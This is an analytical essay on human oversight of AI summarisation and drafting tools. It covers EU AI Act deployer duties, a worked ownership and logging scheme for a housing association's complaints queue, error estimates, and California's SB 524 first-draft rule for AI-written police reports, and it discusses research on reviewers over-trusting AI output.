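Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. If an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer generally has to tell those people. Under this rule, an asylum applicant would learn that a tool had helped with his case, which the Home Office does not tell applicants.

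The overseer does not have to be the decision owner. A team leader could oversee a tool for 20 officials who each decide their own cases, and Article 26 does not require the overseer's name in every case file. The Act requires an organisation to choose overseers, but lets it decide how their role relates to that of the person who signs the decision.

The Act's conditions for overseers resemble those that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Authority roughly corresponds to causal power, while competence and training help with epistemic access. The Act's list does not include time, unless time counts as "support". Cigna's doctors had competence, training and authority but still reportedly signed denials in batches. The European Commission plans further guidelines on the duties for high-risk systems, which could clarify whether support includes a reasonable caseload.

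### The delay until December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up enforcement authorities. It advises companies not to plan for another extension, because the new dates do not depend on the standards being ready.

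Some tools will have longer to comply. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Replacing the language model behind a summary tool might count as a significant change, but an organisation would need to settle that before switching. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

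### One tool in two versions

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office in an EU country receives 30 pages of medical reports from a woman applying for long-term care. An AI tool writes that she can wash, dress and cook without help, and cites pages 4, 11 and 17. It leaves out a physiotherapist's note on page 22 that she could do these things only for about two hours after taking painkillers.

In one version, the official receives only the summary and its citations. In the other, the tool also recommends refusing the benefit and drafts the letter.

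| | Summary with citations | Draft recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Likely classification under the draft guidelines | Exempt, if the tool only summarises and the official must review the reports | High-risk, because the tool evaluates her case |
| Provider's main duty | Document why the exemption applies | Design the tool for human oversight and meet the other high-risk requirements |
| Benefits office's duties under the high-risk rules | None | Assign suitable overseers, keep logs and tell the applicant |
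| Physiotherapist's note | Missing | Missing |

There is good reason to treat the recommendation more strictly than the summary, because it gives the official a ready answer, and disagreeing with it means writing a different letter. With the summary alone, the official still has to decide whether the woman qualifies. The tool also probably involves profiling, because it judges her health and her ability to look after herself.

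In this case, though, the summary nearly answers the question, because anyone who believes that the woman can wash, dress and cook without help will probably refuse her. The citations support those three statements, but none points to page 22. With either version, an official will find the note by reading all the reports but not by reading only the output.

The summary's exemption therefore depends on the rule that the official must review the reports. The provider can put that rule in its instructions, but the office sets the workload, and the exemption leaves the office without high-risk duties. The AI Act classification depends mostly on what the provider intended before any official used the tool. A court applying SCHUFA could look at what officials did in practice and might still find that a summary had settled the case.

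### Whether preparation is influence under another name

Critics of the exemption can point to the provider's incentives. A company that calls its tool preparatory avoids the cost of the high-risk requirements and can offer customers a product that carries fewer duties. It could remove the recommendation from the benefits tool but leave a summary that emphasises every fact in favour of refusal. The European Commission would not regard that summary as neutral, but an authority would have to examine the output to notice the slant. The Act does not require exempt systems to keep the logs that would help the authority do this. Applicants also may not learn that a tool was used, in which case they would not know to complain about it.

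The argument against a wider rule is that many tools are used near a sensitive decision without affecting it. In the draft, software that schedules job interviews or emails applicants to confirm receipt falls within the recruitment category and needs an exemption to leave it. Without Article 6(3), its provider would face the same requirements as a company that ranks candidates. Lawmakers wanted targeted rules, and under a wider rule small offices might give up useful software such as translation tools, or never buy a tool that could have directed the official to page 22.

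A wider rule might also achieve less than its supporters hope, because organisations that needed an overseer for every tool could end up giving the role to whoever was available. The extra duties would help most where they produced evidence, through testing and logs, or required organisations to tell the applicant that a summary existed so that she could correct it.

The objection about burden is convincing for schedulers and duplicate detectors, but much less so for summaries that officials may read instead of the evidence. In the final guidelines, the Commission could keep the exemption for harmless tools but tighten it for these summaries. For example, it could ask providers to have people read the source material and then check the summaries for omissions, and to include the results in their Article 6(4) assessment. That would cost more than a written declaration, but far less than treating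 every summary tool as high-risk.

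## Recording who decides: a worked example for one queue

Neither the AI Act nor data protection law specifies who at the housing association should own each decision in its complaints queue. The association could settle that in advance with an ownership record, which consists of a standing document that assigns each decision to one role and a log of who acted on each case and what they looked at. In this example, the queue receives 300 complaints a day, and six clerks review them, each working seven hours.

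### Six decisions and their owners

The tenant's email went through five decisions before the award. The record should also include a sixth, the number of cases each clerk must handle in a day, because that number strongly affects whether anyone reads the emails.

Many organisations set out such decisions on a responsibility chart, or RACI chart, named after the initials of its four roles. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person answers for the result and makes the final decision. Consulted people give advice before the decision, and informed people hear about it afterwards.

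| Decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's prompt and settings | Systems analyst | Complaints manager | Clerks, gas safety adviser | Complaints officers |
| Cases per clerk per day | Team leader | Head of housing services | Clerks | Board |
| Order of the queue | Duty clerk | Team leader | Gas safety adviser | Complaints manager |
| Closing a case | Clerk | The same clerk | Team leader, if the clerk is unsure | Tenant |
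| Escalating a case | Clerk | The same clerk | Nobody | Tenant |
| Final outcome | Complaints officer | The same officer | Contractor, gas safety adviser | Tenant, clerk |

The usual rule is one accountable role per row, although several people can be responsible or consulted. If the chart made both the clerk and the team leader accountable for closing cases, each could assume that the other had opened the email. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, a second crew member did not reduce errors. Naming two people would also let each blame the other afterwards.

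The clerk is accountable for closures because he can open the email and keep the case open, though giving this role to the most junior person may seem harsh. A team leader in that role would have to answer for perhaps 200 closures a day in cases she had never seen, and her name would mean as little as the batch signatures at Cigna. The clerk needs time to check the emails, so somebody else has to answer for the caseload.

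The tool is left off the chart because it cannot be held responsible for the part of the work it does. The complaints manager is responsible for what the tool routinely produces, including anything the prompt causes it to leave out. The team leader should not have this job, because she wants the queue to move quickly and shorter summaries would help with that regardless of what they omitted. The manager also records each change to the prompt, the model or the categories, with the date and reason, so that anyone investigating a bad summary months later can find the instructions behind it.

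Software teams have already had to decide who is responsible for work that a machine wrote. Programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which a colleague reviews before the changes join the product. AI tools can now write the whole request. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 people with experience of code review what they required before they would start reviewing an AI-written request. Two-thirds wanted it to pass automated tests first, and 57% wanted a clear description. Some 42% looked for evidence that a known human would maintain the code, and 32% checked for an explicit statement of ownership, with one respondent now asking "who will own the change after merge".

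Some teams have made this a formal rule. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that 118 had AI policies. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

The survey relies on reviewers' own accounts of what they do, and fewer than half insisted on a known maintainer. The useful part of the practice is that the submitter takes on the burden before a reviewer spends any effort. In the complaints queue, nobody submits the summary because the software attaches it automatically. The complaints manager is the nearest equivalent to a submitter, and she should have to show that the tool passes its tests before clerks receive its output.

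### What each owner opens and may change

A responsibility chart leaves out what the accountable person must look at, so the record needs another table.

| Owner | Must open before acting | May change | Passes the case or problem to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | The whole email and its attachments | The summary, category and priority | Gas safety adviser for any danger, complaints officer for money or disputed facts |
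| Team leader | Results of a word search on the original emails, and ten low-priority emails picked at random each day | The position of any case | Head of housing services, if cases wait more than two days |
| Complaints officer | The email, the contractor's log and the tenant's earlier complaints | Anything in the file, and awards up to £500 | Complaints manager, for larger awards |
| Complaints manager | Test results, and the emails behind any failed summaries | The prompt, categories and model, or whether to use the tool at all | Head of housing services, if a fault persists |
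| Head of housing services | The size of the backlog and the reading time that cases need | Staffing, daily targets and published waiting times | Board |

The clerk has to open the email because he cannot tell from the summary alone whether it is complete. The Los Angeles Times article *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026) quotes a California model policy that encourages a "responsible human author" to verify that AI-assisted administrative documents are accurate and complete. The policy would be stronger if it specified what the author has to open to check this.

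A clerk can escalate a case without permission, but he owns it until the person he sends it to accepts it. Otherwise an urgent complaint could go unhandled while each of them believes the other has it.

The word search deals with the eight-day wait. It checks the original emails for terms such as "gas", "smoke" and "alarm", so it finds them even if the summary leaves them out, and it would have found the tenant's email on the first day. It would miss an email saying that the thing in the hall kept beeping, so the team leader also opens ten low-priority emails at random.

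### Time to read the emails

Six clerks working seven hours have 2,520 minutes between them, or 8.4 minutes for each of the 300 cases. Suppose reading takes two minutes a page, the pace in the DBS estimate, and the day's complaints vary in length:

- 200 emails of one page take 400 minutes.
- 80 emails of three pages take 480 minutes.
- 20 emails with attachments, 20 pages each in all, take 800 minutes.

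The total is 1,680 minutes, an average of 5.6 per case. If a clerk needs another three minutes to look something up, decide and write down the reason, a case takes 8.6 minutes, slightly more than the 8.4 available. If leave, meetings and phone calls take a quarter of the working day, only 6.3 minutes per case remain, and the association would need nine clerks instead of six.

Six clerks who read everything would finish about 220 cases a day, and after ten working days 800 complaints would be waiting. The head of housing services could hire more people, announce a longer wait, or let clerks close some kinds of complaint unread. Closing exact duplicates unread might be reasonable, but that decision would belong to the head, whose name should go in the log for those closures. If the head does none of these things, clerks will have to choose which emails to skip, and the log will contain only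 their names.

Counting cases also rewards skimming the long ones. The 20 longest of the 300 complaints take nearly half of the reading time, and a summary of a 20-page complaint has to leave out more than a summary of a one-page complaint. A daily target in pages would remove the reward for skimming.

*'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, describes what happens when more machine-written drafts arrive than people can check. Its figures are impressions from an industry panel and conversations with organisations, not measurements. Someone with an AI tool could produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert would then need hours to check and rewrite it. The author of a draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but now the reviewer does more than 80%. Some reviewers "let it go" because they cannot keep up. Tate and Yang also warn that when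 exhausted experts resign, junior colleagues who trust the output more readily may replace them.

### Errors that get through

The association can estimate how many bad summaries lead to bad decisions:

errors that get through = cases × error rate × share missed

Suppose 2% of summaries leave out or distort something that should change how staff handle the case, and clerks miss two-thirds of these errors, about the average for the doctors in the Biro experiment. Then 300 × 0.02 × 2/3 = 4 errors a day would get through, or 1,000 in a year of 250 working days. If the clerks opened the emails and missed only a quarter, 1.5 errors a day would get through, or 375 a year.

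Clerks may check a better model's output less closely, as doctors may with better drafts, so the complaints manager has to remeasure the share of errors clerks miss after each upgrade.

Clerks' corrections don't help with this measurement, because they include only the errors that clerks caught. A second reader could open ten closed cases a day, starting with the email. In a month of 21 working days she would read 210 cases, but at a 2% error rate only about four would have faulty summaries. Planted test cases, which are invented complaints whose summaries omit something serious, give more information. The manager can add 40 of them to the queue each month. If clerks missed ten of the 40, the true share missed would probably lie between 14% and 40%, which is a wide range but clearly better than two-thirds. The association should also run some cases without summaries, since clerks reading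 on their own will miss things too.

### What goes in the log

In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs tells forces to prepare for three questions: who wrote the report, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the force can prove how staff created it. If the clerk had opened the email on the first morning, a log for answering these questions about the tenant's complaint might look like this.

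| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original AI draft | Three missed boiler appointments, wants compensation; "missed appointment"; low priority |
| Tool version | Prompt 14, with the name of the complaints manager who approved it |
| Sources opened | The email, all three pages, from 9.14 to 9.20 |
| Edits | Added the alarm, changed the category to gas safety and the priority to urgent |
| Decision and reason | Escalated: "Carbon monoxide alarm went off twice, battery now out, children in the home" |
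| Name, role and time | The clerk's name, 9.21; the gas safety adviser's name, accepted at 9.25 |
| Workload | 50 cases assigned to this clerk today |

Software can fill in everything except the reason. It can find the edits by comparing the original draft with the final version, so it doesn't need to store every keystroke. The clerk should write the reason in his own words, because a menu of standard reasons would let him finish without thinking about this tenant. If his reason only repeats the summary, he may not have looked further.

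The log records that the email was open, but not whether the clerk read it, since he could leave it on screen while doing something else. Planted cases and second readings test whether he read it.

### California's first-draft rule

American police forces have already fought over what such a log should keep. Axon, a body camera maker, sells Draft One, a tool that turns recorded audio into a draft police report for the officer to edit and sign. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) cites an Australian news report about a Draft One error. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage she said there had been no threats. An officer caught the error, which nobody could have found by proofreading, while testing the tool on an old case.

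California Penal Code section 13663, enacted through SB 524, requires a police force to keep the first draft, defined as the version that AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, the force must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the tool drew on. The report must name the program and carry the officer's signature, which verifies that the officer reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

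The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) analyses an earlier version of the bill, which required the program to maintain the audit trail. The final law gives that duty to the police force, which can be held accountable for a missing record. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and two police associations opposed it.

Draft One did not keep the first draft when the legislature was considering the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, found that the text disappeared once the officer copied it into a report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had told police this was "by design", to avoid "more disclosure headaches" for the company's customers and for prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report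 he types. EFF answered that an AI-assisted report has two authors, unlike a typed one. That answer is convincing and applies equally to a complaint summary. Without the first draft, an investigator cannot tell whether the software omitted the alarm or the clerk deleted it.

EFF also found that a police department in Indiana could not list which of its reports had started in Draft One. A sheriff's office in Florida found more than 3,000 by searching for the disclosure sentence it required in each one. A Colorado department struggled to produce such a list, although Axon had been tracking the reports internally. A housing association should therefore make the AI field searchable and hold the log itself, so it does not have to ask its supplier what its staff did.

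After the governor signed the bill, EFF wrote that forces would have to get Axon to change the product, have officers save drafts themselves, or stop using it. Axon changed the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting, announced for December 2025, that retains the original draft. The setting is off by default, and the software does not save the officer's later edits as separate versions. A force can also have drafts deleted along with the recordings they came from, but Axon warns against this if reports must be kept longer than the recordings. A housing association would have the same problem if it deleted drafts along with emails after one year but kept complaint files for six.

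In November 2026, a court in Arizona dealt with two reports that did not show what the AI had contributed. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that Commissioner Daniel Fenzel released a man arrested for drink-driving because Fenzel could not tell which allegations an AI tool had written. In a domestic disturbance case, the officer had signed the standard Draft One statement that he had reviewed the report. Fenzel found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. Gilbert police, who made that arrest, said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the concern. Even so, the officer's signature did not show how much the AI had contributed, and a saved first draft would have gone a long way towards showing it.

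SB 524 does not require a force to record which parts of the footage the officer watched or why the officer changed the draft. The association's log goes further on both points because the association's main risk is that a clerk never opens the source material.

### What makes people check

A log can reveal poor checking without improving it, and the form of the AI output may matter more. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave only instructions, only answers, or both. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, explained that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system then gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. The 2026 article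 gives no figures, and chatbot help is not the same as a case summary, but a one-sentence summary with a category and a priority is close to a direct answer. The complaints manager could change the screen so that the clerk records whether the email mentions any danger to people before seeing the summary.

Errors that cause no visible failure are the hardest to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was sometimes right, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. An omission in a summary is also a silent defect.

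A clearer display may not help either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The complaints manager should therefore not judge a new screen by asking clerks whether they feel more confident.

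Draft One has two optional features to make officers read its drafts. One plants absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words, though rearranging them counts as a change. According to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, police in Warren, Michigan, tried the tool with planted errors and a minimum of 10% officer-written text. An officer can delete the planted sentences without watching any footage, so the feature tests whether the officer looked at the draft, but not whether they compared it with events. Test cases with a missing fact suit the complaints queue better, because a clerk can pass them only by opening the email.

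Planted cases may also keep clerks alert. In interviews before the experiment, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". The researchers could not tell whether such alertness lasts, and neither the Axon guide nor the Warren pilot reports a measured effect on the errors that reach a final report.

Changing the order of reading might also help. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a standard design in which people made a prediction, saw the AI's advice and then decided. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) had workers choose before they saw a recommendation. Researchers use this order so they can compare the first and last answers to measure how far the AI's advice changed someone's answer. That is a good reason to copy it, but it doesn't show that people who judge first catch more errors. To find out, the association could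 have clerks read the email and note a category before seeing the summary in 30 cases a day, then compare the results on planted cases.

### Whether the record exposes the clerk

A clerk might reasonably see this log as a file on him, because software automatically records his clicks but not the manager's choice of 50 cases a day. If a child fell ill, the association could use the log to prove that he never opened page three, making him the moral crumple zone that Elish described. Draft One's default statement goes a long way toward doing the same to an officer, since it has the officer declare a willingness to testify to the report's accuracy.

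For this reason the log includes the workload and the name of whoever approved the prompt. The association could also let a clerk mark a case "not fully read, no time" without penalty, and send the daily count to the head of housing services. Clerks should give a reason for every decision, so that overriding the tool takes no extra paperwork. Under SB 524, a draft does not count as the officer's statement. The association could adopt the same rule, so that nobody could quote the model's words as the clerk's own.

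Keeping the draft can help an honest clerk because it proves that the omission began with the software. It also reveals when a clerk had time to read the email but was careless, which is fair. But the employer writes these rules and holds the log, so a clerk facing dismissal can rely on the protections only if they are in a policy or contract that someone outside his management can enforce.

### What the record costs

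The record takes time that the tool was supposed to save. With the assumptions above, the daily cost is:

- 100 minutes for clerks to write reasons, at 20 seconds a case, which the three minutes already include;
- 56 minutes for a second reader to open ten closed cases;
- 56 minutes for the team leader to open ten low-priority emails;
- 17 minutes for two planted cases;
- 15 minutes for clerks to note a category first in 30 cases.

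That comes to 244 minutes, or about four hours. If the tool saves two minutes a case by drafting letters and filling in forms, it saves 600 minutes a day, and the association keeps more than half of that time. If it saves half a minute a case, keeping the record takes more time than the tool saves.

AI drafting may save less time than managers expect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the only randomised trial of AI-written police reports at the time, which found no measurable difference in the time officers spent writing. Ian Adams, who led the research, told WXYZ that the tool "didn't actually save officers any time on their reports". Officers still had to check and correct the drafts.

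The association could reduce the work of recording by keeping the full record only for closures and low-priority cases, where a second reader is least likely to see a mistake. It could not fairly count the minutes clerks gain by leaving emails unopened as time saved by the tool, because the tool has not made reading faster in those cases. If most of the saving comes from unopened emails, the association should stop using the tool to summarise the queue and use it to draft letters after a clerk has read the complaint.
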